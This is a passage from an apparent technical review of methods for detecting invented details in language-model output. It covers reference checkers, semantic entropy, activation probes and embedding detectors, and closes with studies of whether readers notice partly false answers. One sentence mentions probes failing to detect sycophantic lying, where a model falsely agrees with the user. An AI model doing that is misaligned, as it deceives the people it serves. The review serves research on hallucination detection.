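*CiteAudit* defines a joint test. A reference passes only if its title, authors, identifier, venue and year all agree with the record:

pass = *m*(title) × *m*(authors) × *m*(identifier) × *m*(venue) × *m*(year)

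Each *m* is 1 if the field agrees and 0 if it doesn't, so one mismatch makes the product zero. The system extracts the fields from a PDF and looks for the reference among those it has already verified. If it finds no match, it searches the web, and if the results are inconclusive, it checks scholarly databases.

The benchmark that comes with the system includes 2,500 false references made by altering real ones:

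- 1,000 have title errors, such as a replaced technical term, a paraphrase or an invented title on the same topic.
- 1,000 have author errors, such as added, missing or altered names, or a wholly invented list.
- 500 have a wrong venue, year or identifier.

A second set contains 467 false references found in real manuscripts, some with several errors. The first set also includes 3,586 genuine references, and the second includes 2,889.

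| Checker | Altered set: false caught | Altered set: genuine flagged | Manuscripts: false caught | Manuscripts: genuine flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CiteAudit's system | 97.1% | 3.8% | 95.1% | 5.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 91.4% | 0% | 78.4% | 47.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 75.2% | 14.2% | 75.2% | 14.3% |
| GPTZero | 72.4% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 47.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 93.8% | 74.7% | 26.2% |

CiteAudit's system performed best, though the same team built the system, made the benchmark and checked the labels. The team argues that the altered references resemble natural errors because GPTZero caught the same share of both. But GPTZero and GPT-5.2 both raised more false alarms on the manuscripts, which weakens the argument. GPTZero flagged nearly three times as many genuine references there, and GPT-5.2 went from flagging none to flagging almost half. Part of the problem is that the commercial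 models did not reliably search, even when told to.

The system's working rules are also looser than the formula. The judging model must require academic titles to match word for word, but it may accept shortened author lists and differences in venue and year between a preprint and its published version. It should reject an author list only if there is no real overlap in surnames or if other names replace "a non-trivial subset" of them. The MuSR entry has one wrong name out of four, along with a wrong venue and year, so it could pass or fail under these rules. It would clearly fail the test in *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), which counts a reference as false if no such paper exists or if at least two key fields are wrong.

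Which checker performs best depends on whether real papers with wrong details count as false references. HALLMARK includes bibtex-updater, a program that compares references with databases, and a two-stage system that passes the program's uncertain cases to a language model with search tools. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the second stage, the system caught 99.0% of false references and flagged 3.7% of valid ones. The researchers call this an upper bound because they developed bibtex-updater alongside the benchmark. When they treated real papers with wrong details as acceptable, bibtex-updater alone performed best.

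HALLMARK also adds to the evidence that errors close to a real record are harder to catch, at least from memory. Language models without search had the most trouble with titles that differed from a real one by a word or two, and with author lists swapped between papers. The two-stage system's high score suggests that looking up the record removes much of this difficulty.

Because false references are rare, most of a checker's flags can still fall on real ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger take 2% as a realistic share of false references in submitted papers. At that rate, only one in every six to ten flags from the best independent checkers they tested would point to a false reference. At the same rate, CiteAudit's system would be right in about 27% of its flags if it performed as it did on real manuscripts. A flag is therefore a reason to check the reference, but not enough to accuse the author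 who cited it.

### Where the sources run out

Checking claims against a source is less reliable when the source has little information on the subject. Min and colleagues found that ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the people most often mentioned in training text to 16% for the rarest. Most of that fall probably reflects real errors, but thin records can also make true claims look false. When the researchers examined 30 of PerplexityAI's claims that annotators had marked as unsupported, they found that three had been marked wrongly. One was the correct claim that Zamfir Arbore worked for the newspaper *Românul*, which was in Wikipedia's article on the newspaper but not in the one on Arbore.

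Kekatos and colleagues stress that a missing record doesn't show that a claim is false. Some systems therefore use a third label for claims with too little evidence, but many comparisons merge this label with "refuted". Readers can also easily take "not supported" to mean "invented".

Reference checkers make the same mistake. The tool described in *Hallucination Detector* (2026) scores a reference by its best match in Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and labels anything below 60 out of 100 as likely hallucinated. If the database is overloaded and returns nothing, the score is zero. In HALLMARK, giving GPT-5.1 access to three databases raised the share of false references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised the share of valid ones it wrongly flagged from 41% to 48%. The model tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match, although each database lacks many real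 papers. The researchers recommend flagging a reference only if every database lacks it or a field in the reference contradicts a database record, and having a person check the rest.

Large surveys can estimate how many references are false even when databases lack records of some real ones, but they can't identify which references are false. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) describes a search for cited titles in bibliographic databases. The share without a match was steady until late 2022 and rose sharply in 2023. The researchers treated the earlier level as their method's error rate and counted only the excess. Because they compared titles, the total would not include real titles cited with false authors.

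Sources can also be wrong. Wikipedia's article on the film producer Sajid Nadiadwala stated in one place that *Kick* brought him various awards for a first-time director, but a table in the same article listed only one. PerplexityAI repeated the false claim, and a checker that retrieved the Wikipedia sentence would have confirmed it.

A web search for the nonexistent "Neuralrgb-d" paper could likewise have seemed to confirm that it exists, by returning the preprint that had already cited it. CiteAudit's judging model must reject evidence that consists only of another paper's bibliography and requires an independent record of the publication. Such a rule is harder to apply to ordinary claims, because two web pages that agree may both have copied a third, or a model may have written them. Kekatos and colleagues also cite work in which planted evidence manipulated fact-checking systems.

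## Detecting invention from the model's own signals

Looking up each claim takes time, and it fails where the sources are incomplete or wrong. Other methods use no outside sources and look for signs of invention in how a model's answers vary, in its internal activity, or in the wording of the answer.

### Asking the same question again

When a model has learned a fact well, it gives most of the probability to one answer, though it may word that answer in many ways. When it hasn't, it spreads the probability over several plausible answers, so repeated runs differ. DeepSeek-V3, for example, gave three different birthdays for Adam Kalai. Farquhar and colleagues built a detector on this difference. It computes *semantic entropy*, a measure of how much the meanings of several sampled answers differ:

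1. Ask the model the same question several times. Farquhar and colleagues used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, which another language model judges.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups:

SE = −Σ *p*(*c*) ln *p*(*c*)

Here *p*(*c*) is the probability of group *c*. A simpler version of the method estimates this probability as the share of sampled answers that fall into the group, and it works about as well as the full version.

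Suppose a model writes the MuSR reference five times, with these made-up results:

| Field | Five answers | Share of each meaning | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| First author | "Sprague", "Z. Sprague", "Zayne Sprague", "Sprague, Z.", "Sprague, Zayne" | 1 | 0 |
| Venue | EMNLP three times, ICLR once, ACL once | 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.95 |
| Fourth author | Five different people | 0.2 each | 1.61 |

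For the venue, the sum is −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.95. The first author, an anchor, stays the same in every run, while the venue and the fourth author change. The calculation must group answers by meaning, because counting different wordings as different answers would give the first author an entropy of 1.61 as well.

A single entropy for the whole reference would show that there is a problem somewhere in it, but not which field to check. Each of the five references names a different fourth author, so none of them implies another, and the entropy is 1.61, the maximum for five answers.

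Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on short answers in 30 combinations of models and question sets. It predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy based on wording. The method sometimes groups answers incorrectly. A model was asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and it answered "1 October 1998" on some runs and "1998" on others. The method put these answers in separate groups, so it treated a correct answer as doubtful.

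For longer texts, they developed a version that scores each claim separately. They had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 little-known people and split them into 150 claims, 45 of them false. For each claim, a model wrote six questions that the claim might answer, and GPT-4 answered every question three more times. The claim's score was the average entropy over its six questions. They used questions because a regenerated sentence might cover a different topic, such as the person's family instead of their career.

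This version can locate a false detail, and it performed better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true. But it needs 18 new answers per claim, or about 130 for an average biography in the test. Farquhar and colleagues found that most errors came from the generated questions, which sometimes didn't address the main point of the claim.

### Details invented the same way every time

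If the model had named EMNLP in all five runs, the venue's entropy would have been zero, like the first author's. Repeated sampling measures whether an answer is stable, and a false answer can be stable too. Farquhar and colleagues say that their method does not address errors a model makes consistently, such as misconceptions learned from its training data.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) measured this weakness by testing detectors separately on errors that varied between runs and errors that recurred. The best methods reached an AUROC of about 0.90 on the varying errors, but semantic entropy did no better than guessing on the recurring ones, and sometimes did worse. It can do worse than guessing because a recurring error has near-zero entropy, while some correct answers vary a little. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity also did worse on recurring errors, but generally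 still outperformed methods that need no training.

Sampling therefore catches some invented details much more easily than others. An invented birthday will probably vary between samples, because no date is more plausible than the rest. But a detail with an obvious default may recur. GPT-3.5 often gave the same few cities as basketball players' birthplaces, so it could easily repeat the same wrong answer for a player born in a smaller town. If so, sampling is most likely to miss the most plausible inventions.

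A second model may help, because models do not all repeat the same errors. *The Detectability Gap* (2026) found that the same question can produce a recurring error in one model and a varying one in another. *Verify when Uncertain* (2025) describes a detector that compares a model's answers with those of another model. It cuts costs considerably by using the second model only when the first model's answers agree moderately with each other. However, an error that recurs in every run produces perfect agreement, so it would never be checked against the second model. Comparing the models every time would avoid this problem but cost more, and it could still miss errors that both models make, possibly including false references already in circulation.

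### Probes that mark the false words

A probe uses the model's internal activity to score each word separately as the model writes, without needing repeated answers. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to mark invented names, dates, places and citations in long answers.

To get training examples with the false parts marked, they wrote thousands of prompts about specialised topics, famous people, research literature and court cases, and asked five open models to answer with as many specific details as possible. Claude Sonnet 4 then searched the web for each name, date or other *entity* in the answers and labeled it as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The last two labels counted as hallucinated. They trained the main probes on about 25,000 labeled answers.

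The simplest probe computes

*p*ᵢ = σ(**w** · **h**ᵢ + *b*)

where **h**ᵢ is the model's internal state at token *i*, close to the last layer. Training sets the weights **w** and the constant *b*, and the function σ turns the result into a probability between 0 and 1. An entity's score is the highest score of any of its tokens. In "born in 2002", for instance, only the last two digits may be wrong, so averaging over the whole phrase would weaken the signal.

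A stronger version, the LoRA probe, also trains small additions to the model's own weights. These additions can change what the model writes. In Llama-3.1-8B, a penalty for such changes kept the changes very small, and the probe's AUROC with the penalty was 0.89. The table gives the results for Llama-3.3-70B.

| Test | Semantic entropy (AUROC) | Simple probe (AUROC) | LoRA probe (AUROC) | False items caught by LoRA probe at 10% false alarms |
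|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 72% |
| Long medical answers | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.91 | 71% |
| Short trivia answers | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 95% |
| Mathematics | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.88 | 65% |

The medical questions came from a dataset kept out of training, though the training prompts also covered medicine. Mathematics was further from the training material, so the probes' performance there is encouraging. However, that test only measured whether the probes could tell right solutions from wrong ones, not whether they could find the mistake.

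The comparison on long answers is probably unfair to semantic entropy. Obeso and colleagues cut the text off just before an entity and sampled ten continuations. As Farquhar and colleagues had warned, continuations can differ because they turn to another subject, even when the model has learned the fact. The version of semantic entropy that asks specific questions might have done better. The probes still did better on short answers, where this problem hardly arises, but that test included only questions that the model got right in all five attempts or wrong in all five.

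If a probe catches about 70% of false entities and flags 10% of true ones, nearly three in four of its flags will be mistaken when only one of an answer's 20 entities is false. Some of the probes' apparent mistakes may be errors in the labels, though. The labeling system found 81% of the 904 errors that the researchers planted in text based on Wikipedia, and it wrongly flagged 16% of the unaltered entities it checked.

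Obeso and colleagues also used the probe to stop an answer when any token's score passed 0.5. For every 1,000 questions from SimpleQA, their figures imply the following results for Llama-3.3-70B:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the probe | 212 | 549 | 239 |
| With the probe | 96 | 95 | 809 |

The probe removed more than four fifths of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones. Obeso and colleagues consider this impractical for ordinary use.

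Probes trained only on short trivia answers scored about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, regardless of how many short examples they had. Probes trained on long answers lost less than 0.05 when tested on short ones. Long answers mix true and false details, and a probe apparently has to see such mixtures to learn to tell the true details from the false. Asking the model whether a sentence contained a hallucination worked poorly on long answers, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.68, even after the researchers removed every sentence that mixed supported and unsupported entities.

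The method's main weakness is that a blend may falsely link real entities without containing an invented one. The labeling instructions partly address this by requiring an entity to be correct in its context, so "EMNLP" in the MuSR reference should count as false. When no single entity was wrong, the system sometimes marked a longer phrase, such as a claim that the US Senate never ratified something because Senator Henry Jackson opposed it. Obeso and colleagues acknowledge that false links between real entities are hard to fit into their scheme. They report similar accuracy across names, dates and other types of entity, but give no separate score for false links.

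Later work also scores small pieces of text. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the weighted sum with a small neural network, which can respond to more complex patterns. *Scalable Token-Level Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2026) scores every token of an answer and evaluates the detector by what share of the false tokens it finds and what share of its flags are correct. *Features as Rewards* (2026) uses one probe to find where an entity begins and ends and another to detect whether it is hallucinated. Two more probes score the model's attempts to correct or retract the entity.

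### Moving a probe to another model or subject

Companies rarely give outsiders the access needed to probe the model that wrote an answer. Outsiders can instead have another model read the finished text and apply a probe to that model's internal activity. When Obeso and colleagues tried this with five models, the AUROC usually fell by only 0.02 to 0.04. Larger models were better at judging other models' answers. Their own answers were also harder for other models to judge, perhaps because a small model has not learned some of the facts that a large one states correctly.

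*Grounding Probes* (2026) applies the same idea to answers that should follow a supplied document. The probe had an AUROC of 0.894 when the researchers pooled all the tasks, but 0.859 when they computed it for each task and averaged the results. The pooled figure is higher because some tasks produce more hallucinations than others, so a probe can score higher by recognising the task. The probes scored 0.837 to 0.943 for question answering when tested on a different dataset, and did worse on dialogue and summaries.

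Performance can drop much more when a detector is applied to a new subject. In *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, Vaddi and Vaddi (2026) trained classifiers on the small set of neurons that best predicted errors in each of six domains. They tested five models with 3 to 8 billion weights. The average AUROC was 0.783 within a domain and 0.563 in a different one, which is close to guessing.

The good medical results of Obeso and colleagues don't contradict this, because their training prompts already covered medicine and the probes' task was still to detect invented entities. Their result in mathematics is harder to reconcile with it, though they trained their probes on far more material (about 25,000 answers, compared with 1,000 questions in each of Vaddi and Vaddi's domains). Vaddi and Vaddi changed the task as well as the subject, from trivia questions to judging the mood of financial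 news, making moral judgements and finding security flaws in code. They counted every wrong answer as a hallucination, although misjudging the mood of a news item doesn't involve inventing anything. The choice of neurons was also unstable. Two runs that differed only in their random seed shared, on average, less than half of all the neurons that either had selected. Vaddi and Vaddi's study is good evidence against a universal error detector, but weaker evidence that a probe for invented names would fail in a new field.

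*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) suggests that training probes on a broader range of examples can help. Probes on Llama-3.3-70B scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement they were trained on. Those trained on any of five related kinds of truth also worked on the other four, but failed to detect sycophantic lying, in which a model falsely agrees with the user. A probe trained on all the datasets together did well on each. A general signal therefore exists, but a probe trained on a narrow set of examples may not find it.

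A detector that ranks answers well in a new field can still flag far too many or too few. The AUROC does not show this because it does not depend on the threshold for a warning. In *HalluScan* (2026), 93% of answers to scientific questions contained hallucinations, compared with 2.5% of answers to common-sense questions. The F1 score combines the share of errors found with the share of flags that are right. Thresholds chosen on subjects with many errors gave an F1 score of 0.06 on the common-sense questions, where flagging every answer would have scored about 0.05.

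### Why "Sydney" resembles "Canberra"

Some users have only a question and one answer, and cannot resample the model or read its internal activity. *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs* (Marín, 2026) examines which errors a program could detect from these two texts alone. The program uses a *sentence encoder*, a model that turns a text into a vector called an *embedding*. The encoder is trained to give nearby embeddings to texts that belong together, such as a question and a suitable answer.

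Marín distinguishes three types of error:

- **Unfaithfulness:** The answer ignores a supplied document and stays closer to the question than to the document.
- **Confabulation:** The answer moves outside the region where plausible answers to the question lie, for example by describing an invented mechanism. This is a third technical meaning of the word, different from those of Farquhar and Kim.
- **Factual error within the frame:** The answer has the right subject, vocabulary and form but the wrong content.

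For the second type, the method compares the direction from question to answer with the usual direction for correct answers. If **q** and **r** are the embeddings of the question and the answer, each scaled to length 1, the score is

Γ = **μ** · (**r** − **q**) / |**r** − **q**|

where **μ** is the average direction in a set of verified pairs, also scaled to length 1. A correct answer should have a typical Γ, and an answer that drifts to an unrelated subject should have a lower one.

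To test such methods on realistic errors, Marín collected 212 pairs of answers in nine fields. In each pair, one answer came from reliable sources and the other from a single non-expert who had to answer from memory. A simple detector that picked the answer closer to the question chose the correct one in 69% to 78% of pairs, depending on the encoder, compared with 50% for guessing. On HaluEval, a popular set of false answers written by ChatGPT, the same detector was right 88% to 97% of the time.

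Marín suggests that HaluEval is easier because a model instructed to write something false leaves traces of the instruction. But when Claude was instructed to write false answers to the 212 questions, the detector did about as badly on them (73% to 76%) as on those written by humans. Some other feature of HaluEval must explain much of the gap. High scores on HaluEval are weak evidence of how well a detector will do on harder cases.

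Detection depended more on the kind of error than on who wrote it. When asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, the non-expert described the repair of misfolded proteins, which brought in vocabulary from another part of biology. Detection reached 87.8% in fields with errors like this, but 56.9% in technical fields, where an answer can keep the standard form and change only the content.

Marín's example of the third type is a model that names Sydney as the capital of Australia. Sydney and Canberra are both Australian cities and both fit the question, so an encoder places the two answers in almost the same region. Marín predicts that no measure based on these angles can tell which is true. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions with true answers and common misconceptions, gave these results:

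| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Γ, with separate data for the average direction | 0.535 |
| Closeness of answer to question | 0.365 |
| Classifier for whether one text implies another | 0.311 |
| Classifier trained on the embeddings | 0.731 |

The first score is consistent with guessing. The next two are below 0.5, so those methods tended to rank the misconception above the true answer. The trained classifier did better, but Marín attributes its success to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more cautious. These results show that the methods measured something other than truth, but they don't prove that no encoder can separate true answers from false ones. Marín calls the prediction a working hypothesis.

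Even so, most blends fit the third type of error. A blend keeps the subject of the question and most of a correct answer but replaces one value with another of the same kind, such as ICLR with EMNLP. The more anchors it contains, the smaller the false share of the text and the closer its embedding should be to that of the correct answer, which makes the error harder for this method to detect. Results on biographies written by GPT-3 are consistent with this. Annotators had marked a sentence as inaccurate if any detail was wrong, and on these sentences Γ did worse than the implication classifier, although it had clearly beaten that classifier on errors identified by experts in specialist fields.

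### Errors that survive rewording

A sampling method repeats one question, but a model may also answer differently when the wording changes. Kim and colleagues used this to sort wrong answers and then tested whether existing methods could handle each kind. They put trivia questions and SimpleQA questions to Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, varying the wording, instructions and sampling settings. If the original answer was wrong, the question received one of three labels:

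- **Semantic illusion:** At least one variation produced the right answer.
- **Expressed uncertainty:** No variation produced the right answer, but at least one made the model express doubt or decline.
- **Confabulation:** Every variation produced a wrong answer without any doubt.

"Persistent error" is a clearer name for the third label. Testing more rewordings can reclassify a persistent error as a semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the measured share of persistent errors is an upper limit.

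When the researchers asked the models only for an answer, 36% of the errors were persistent, 62% were semantic illusions and 2% were expressed uncertainty. When they added one instruction allowing the models to say "I don't know", persistent errors fell to 4% and expressed uncertainty rose to 32%. The models then expressed doubt at least once on most of the questions that had produced persistent errors.

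Kim and colleagues then evaluated 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The methods saw only the original question, never the rewordings or the labels. Seven of them detect errors by estimating uncertainty, and these are their average results:

| | Persistent error | Semantic illusion | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score, without the invitation to express doubt | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
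| Missed, without the invitation | 34% | 36% | 23% |
| Score, with the invitation | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.57 |
| Missed, with the invitation | 50% | 36% | 31% |

A higher score means the detector rates a hallucination as more likely. The detectors gave their highest scores to answers that expressed uncertainty, which Kim and colleagues do not count as hallucinations. They conclude that a method can look good by flagging answers that already express doubt, where readers need the least help. Once the models could express doubt, the detectors missed half of the remaining persistent errors.

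The criticism depends partly on how the questions were labeled. A question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model showed doubt under any one variation, so the answer to the original question may still have been a confident falsehood, which a detector would have been correct to flag. The results also varied widely among the seven detectors, with standard deviations of 21 to 34 percentage points in the share missed, so the averages are a poor guide to any one method.

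Methods based on the model's own statements of confidence were best at finding expressed uncertainty and worst at finding persistent errors. Among the uncertainty-based methods, those that used the model's internal activity found the most persistent errors, and found more persistent errors than semantic illusions. Methods that compared the meanings of several answers were best at correcting semantic illusions. Each group contained only two to four methods, and some methods belonged to two groups.

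This fits the results for recurring errors, on which probes did worse than usual but better than semantic entropy. A model's internal activity can show signs of invention that don't appear in its text, as when Bielik's activity differed between real and invented athletes. Correcting errors is harder than detecting them. Uncertainty-based methods corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions and 4% of the persistent errors, whereas methods that used outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the persistent errors.

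The study used only questions with one short answer, so it did not test whether a detector can find a false detail among true ones. In a long answer, each invented detail could be of either kind. Resampling might catch an invented venue that changes when someone rewords the request, but a venue the model never gets right has to be looked up.

### Comparing the detectors

| | Repeated sampling | Probes | Text embeddings |
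|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | Several answers from the model | Internal activity of the model, or of an open model reading the text | One question and one answer |
| Cost | About ten extra answers, or 18 per claim in a long text | Very low while the model writes, but labeled training data are expensive | Very low |
| Can it locate the false part? | Only if someone first splits the text into claims | Yes, word by word | No, it scores the whole answer |
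| Blends it is likely to miss | Those with a detail that recurs in every run | Those that link real things falsely, and those unlike the training data | Those with a wrong value in a correct frame |

Probes have the clearest advantage for detecting blends of true and invented details, because they can flag a false date without flagging the true name beside it. Repeated sampling is better for someone who can use a model only through a company's website or programming interface and has no open model to run the answers through. Embeddings are useful mainly for detecting answers that stray from the subject or ignore a document, and a typical blend does neither.

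The methods also work well as a first stage before claim checking. A probe could select the few doubtful entities in a long answer, and a claim checker could then look up only those. This would avoid most of the searches, but the checker would never examine a false detail that the probe missed.

It is uncertain how well any of these methods would work in ordinary use. The studies of sampling and probes mostly used test questions or prompts written to produce many facts, and Marín's false answers came from one person. Ren and colleagues collected 800 responses from real conversations, but the only detectors they tested were language models instructed to judge whether a response contained a hallucination. When judging each response alone, the best of six models, Qwen3-32B, found 65% of the hallucinated responses, and 63% of the responses it flagged were hallucinated. Its F1 score was 0.64,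 compared with 0.48 for flagging every response. Letting several models vote did not improve on the best single model, which suggests that the models made many of the same mistakes.

No detector can be expected to agree perfectly with these labels. Three trained people independently labeled half of the conversations, and the average F1 score between pairs of them was only 0.74. The labels also cover responses that contradicted themselves or missed the question, which a detector of invented details would be unlikely to flag.

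## Whether readers notice and can correct a partly true answer

Most answers reach readers without passing through a detector, so readers usually have to notice invented details themselves. A reader who notices one can tell the model, but the model may fail to correct it or may leave other invented details in place.

### Slight and strong falsehoods

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested how often people recognise false answers. They had GPT-3.5 answer 54 questions from TruthfulQA and checked the answers by hand. They then told the model to write two false versions of each answer, one with "subtle fabrications" and one with "substantial and noticeable" ones. One true answer gives Napoleon's height as 5 feet 6.5 inches (1.69 metres). The subtle version gives it as 5 feet 4 inches and describes him as notably short for his time, and the substantial version gives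 it as 7 feet 2 inches.

Each of 419 people rated 18 answers, six of each kind, from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half the people saw, with every answer, a warning that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. A rating of 1 or 2 counted as correct for a false answer, and a rating of 4 or 5 counted as correct for a genuine one.

| Answer | Judged correctly, no warning | Unsure, no warning | Judged correctly, with warning |
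|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 72.5% | 18.9% | 72.1% |
| Slightly false | 25.3% | 24.6% | 31.8% |
| Strongly false | 48.4% | 24.3% | 57.4% |

Without a warning, people rated half of the slightly false answers as accurate. A warning helped them recognise false answers without making them distrust genuine ones, but it did not significantly change how often they liked or shared false answers.

Nahar and colleagues describe these results as near or below chance, because two of the five ratings counted as correct and random ratings would score 40%. That comparison is too harsh because it counts "unsure" as a failure. A fairer baseline is the share of genuine answers that people rated as inaccurate, which was about 9% without a warning. They rated slightly false answers as inaccurate nearly three times as often, so they could tell the two apart to some extent.

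The study does not show that true details make false ones harder to notice. Both false versions kept parts of the genuine answer, and they differed in plausibility as well as in how much was false. Almost anyone can reject the claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall. The slightly false version matches the popular belief that he was short, and may have sounded more credible than the truth. TruthfulQA consists of questions that invite such misconceptions, so this could have happened with other answers too.

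### An experiment that would isolate partial truth

To measure the effect of partial truth, researchers would have to keep the false claim the same and change only the text around it. With the claim that Haruki Murakami won the 2023 Nobel Prize in Literature, they could compare four versions:

| Version | Text around the false claim |
|---|---|
| Alone | None |
| Familiar blend | True facts that most readers know |
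| Unfamiliar blend | True facts that few readers know |
| Mostly false | Invented facts that sound as plausible as the unfamiliar true ones |

People other than the readers would first rate how plausible each claim sounds by itself. Readers would then mark every claim they doubted, because a single rating for the whole answer wouldn't show which part they noticed. Other copies of the text would need a true claim in place of the false one. Otherwise the researchers could not tell whether the surrounding text made readers worse at spotting the falsehood or just less suspicious in general.

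Readers who rely on memory should do equally well with the unfamiliar blend and the mostly false version, because they can't tell which of the surrounding facts are true. The true facts can affect only readers who recognise them or look them up. Half of the readers should therefore have a search engine, to test whether confirming the true facts makes them stop checking before they reach the false one.

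If 50% of readers caught the claim in one version and 40% in another, the experiment would need about 385 readers per version to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, assuming each reader judged one answer.

The closest existing evidence comes from *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025). The researchers took sound explanations of moral judgements about a scene, shown to readers as a picture with a short text, and put a single kind of error into some of the explanations. Each of 800 people read one explanation and said whether it contained a factual or logical error.

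| Explanation | Readers who reported an error |
|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% |
| A necessary step left out | 39.4% |
| An invented detail added | 66.3% |
| A contradiction added | 69.0% |

Two thirds of the readers noticed an invented detail in an otherwise accurate explanation, which counts against the idea that accurate text usually hides a false detail within it. But these readers could compare the text with the picture, and they were asked directly about errors. Someone who asks a chatbot for a biography usually has nothing to compare it with and isn't thinking about errors.

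Omissions were the hardest errors to spot. A reader of the faulty MuSR reference would also struggle to notice that two authors are missing, because nothing in the entry looks wrong.

Confident wording, such as "it is evident that", lowered readers' odds of reporting an error by about 39% compared with neutral wording. Readers who agreed with the final judgement also reported fewer errors. Park and colleagues suggest that agreement reduces scrutiny, but noticing an error may also have made readers less likely to agree.

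### Why true details may lower scrutiny

The sentence about Moses and the Ark, which researchers used to test confabulating patients, comes from experiments with healthy people. In 1981, Erickson and Mattson asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark. Most people answered "two", although they knew that the Ark was Noah's. They had read the question aloud, so they had not skipped the name. The effect, now called the *Moses illusion*, depends on the resemblance between Moses and Noah. Both are Old Testament figures, and hardly anyone would accept Nixon in Noah's place.

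In a 1991 study by Reder and Kusbit, participants missed many distorted questions even though they had been told to look out for them. This is evidence against the explanation that people notice the mistake and politely answer the question they think was meant. Reder and Kusbit concluded that people only roughly compare a sentence with what they remember and accept a match that is close enough.

A blended fabrication is likely to pass such a rough comparison, since EMNLP resembles ICLR about as closely as Moses resembles Noah.

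The comparison is limited because people who fall for the Moses illusion have the correct answer in memory, while someone who asks a chatbot a question often does not. Without that knowledge, reading the text more carefully will not reveal the error. The illusion also shows that readers can miss an error even when they know the correct answer. Cantor and Marsh found in 2017 that specialists in history and biology missed fewer distortions in their own field but still missed some.

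True details can also make a claim feel more credible without providing any evidence for it. In 2012, Newman and colleagues showed people the names of celebrities. Some participants judged the claim that each celebrity was alive, and others judged the claim that each was dead. When a name was unfamiliar, adding a photograph of the celebrity at work made people more likely to accept either claim. A short written description had a similar effect. The photographs and descriptions were accurate but irrelevant to whether the person was alive, so this is the most direct evidence that true details can make a false claim more believable. However, the participants answered quickly, and slower readers might be less affected.

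A third possibility concerns readers who do check. Someone who searches for the title in the MuSR reference will find a real paper and may stop there. If a reference has *n* fields, *k* of them false, and the reader checks one field at random and stops if it is right, the chance of finding an error is

*k*/*n*

If a citation gives the right title but the wrong authors, venue and year, a reader who checks one of these four details at random has a 75% chance of finding an error. But readers don't choose at random. The title is the natural thing to search for, and a reader who always starts there and stops when it matches will never find the errors. The studies of reliance described below mostly did not record how often people stop this early.

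### Lies inside true stories

People who lie also often change only part of a true story. In a 2025 study of 2,088 statements, Loconte and Kleinberg had people write a true account of something that had happened to them, rewrite it with lies in it, and mark the lies. The typical deceptive version was about two thirds true, and many of the lies drew on the writer's other experiences. A language model trained to separate the true accounts from the altered ones was right only 64% of the time. Loconte and Kleinberg attribute the difficulty to how closely the altered accounts resemble true ones.

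In contrast, an earlier experiment by Verigin, Meijer and Vrij in 2020 found no difference in quality between lies that people had placed in an otherwise true story and lies from wholly invented stories. If telling the truth about everything else made a lie easier to tell well, the lies in the otherwise true stories should have been richer in detail.

The two results are compatible. Embedding a lie in a true story can make the whole story harder to classify even if the lie itself is no better, because less of the story is false. The same dilution affects automatic checkers. Neither experiment tested whether readers who can look things up would miss more embedded lies. A liar can also choose to lie about the part nobody can check, whereas a model may invent something easy to look up, such as a paper's venue.

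### Doubting, checking and relying

A person may doubt an answer without checking it, or check it without finding the error. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) therefore separates three responses that studies often treat as one. *Scepticism* is recognising that an answer may be wrong or need checking, *verification* is comparing it with another source, and *reliance* is letting it affect a decision. Nearly all the studies reviewed in the paper measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or verification directly. If a warning doesn't change people's decisions, a study that measures only reliance can't show whether they ignored the warning or tried to check the answer and failed.

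Blanchard and colleagues found weak and mixed evidence that general warnings work. In one experiment with medical students, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how often they took its diagnostic advice. Nahar and colleagues may have found a better result because their participants only had to judge and react to answers and lost nothing by rating one lower, while the medical students had to make a diagnosis.

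General warnings may also repeat what most people already believe. Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues (2026), in *Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes*, surveyed 1,503 US adults in May 2025. About 70% thought that AI tools make mistakes at least sometimes. Respondents disliked statements that AI can be wrong and preferred advice to verify the results, though some wanted to know how to do that. Three of the five researchers work for Google, which has to put such notices on its own products. The survey measured which wording people liked and did not test which wording made them check.

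Other cues affect readers more. According to Blanchard and colleagues, people relied less on wrong answers when the answers cited sources or contained noticeable inconsistencies. Explanations without sources made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. The reviewers suggest that a source makes an answer easier to check, while an explanation can make it feel complete without helping readers check it.

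Sources may help readers less when an answer mixes true and invented details. A reference can link to the right paper but name the wrong authors, as with "Programming Is Hard – Or at Least It Used to Be".

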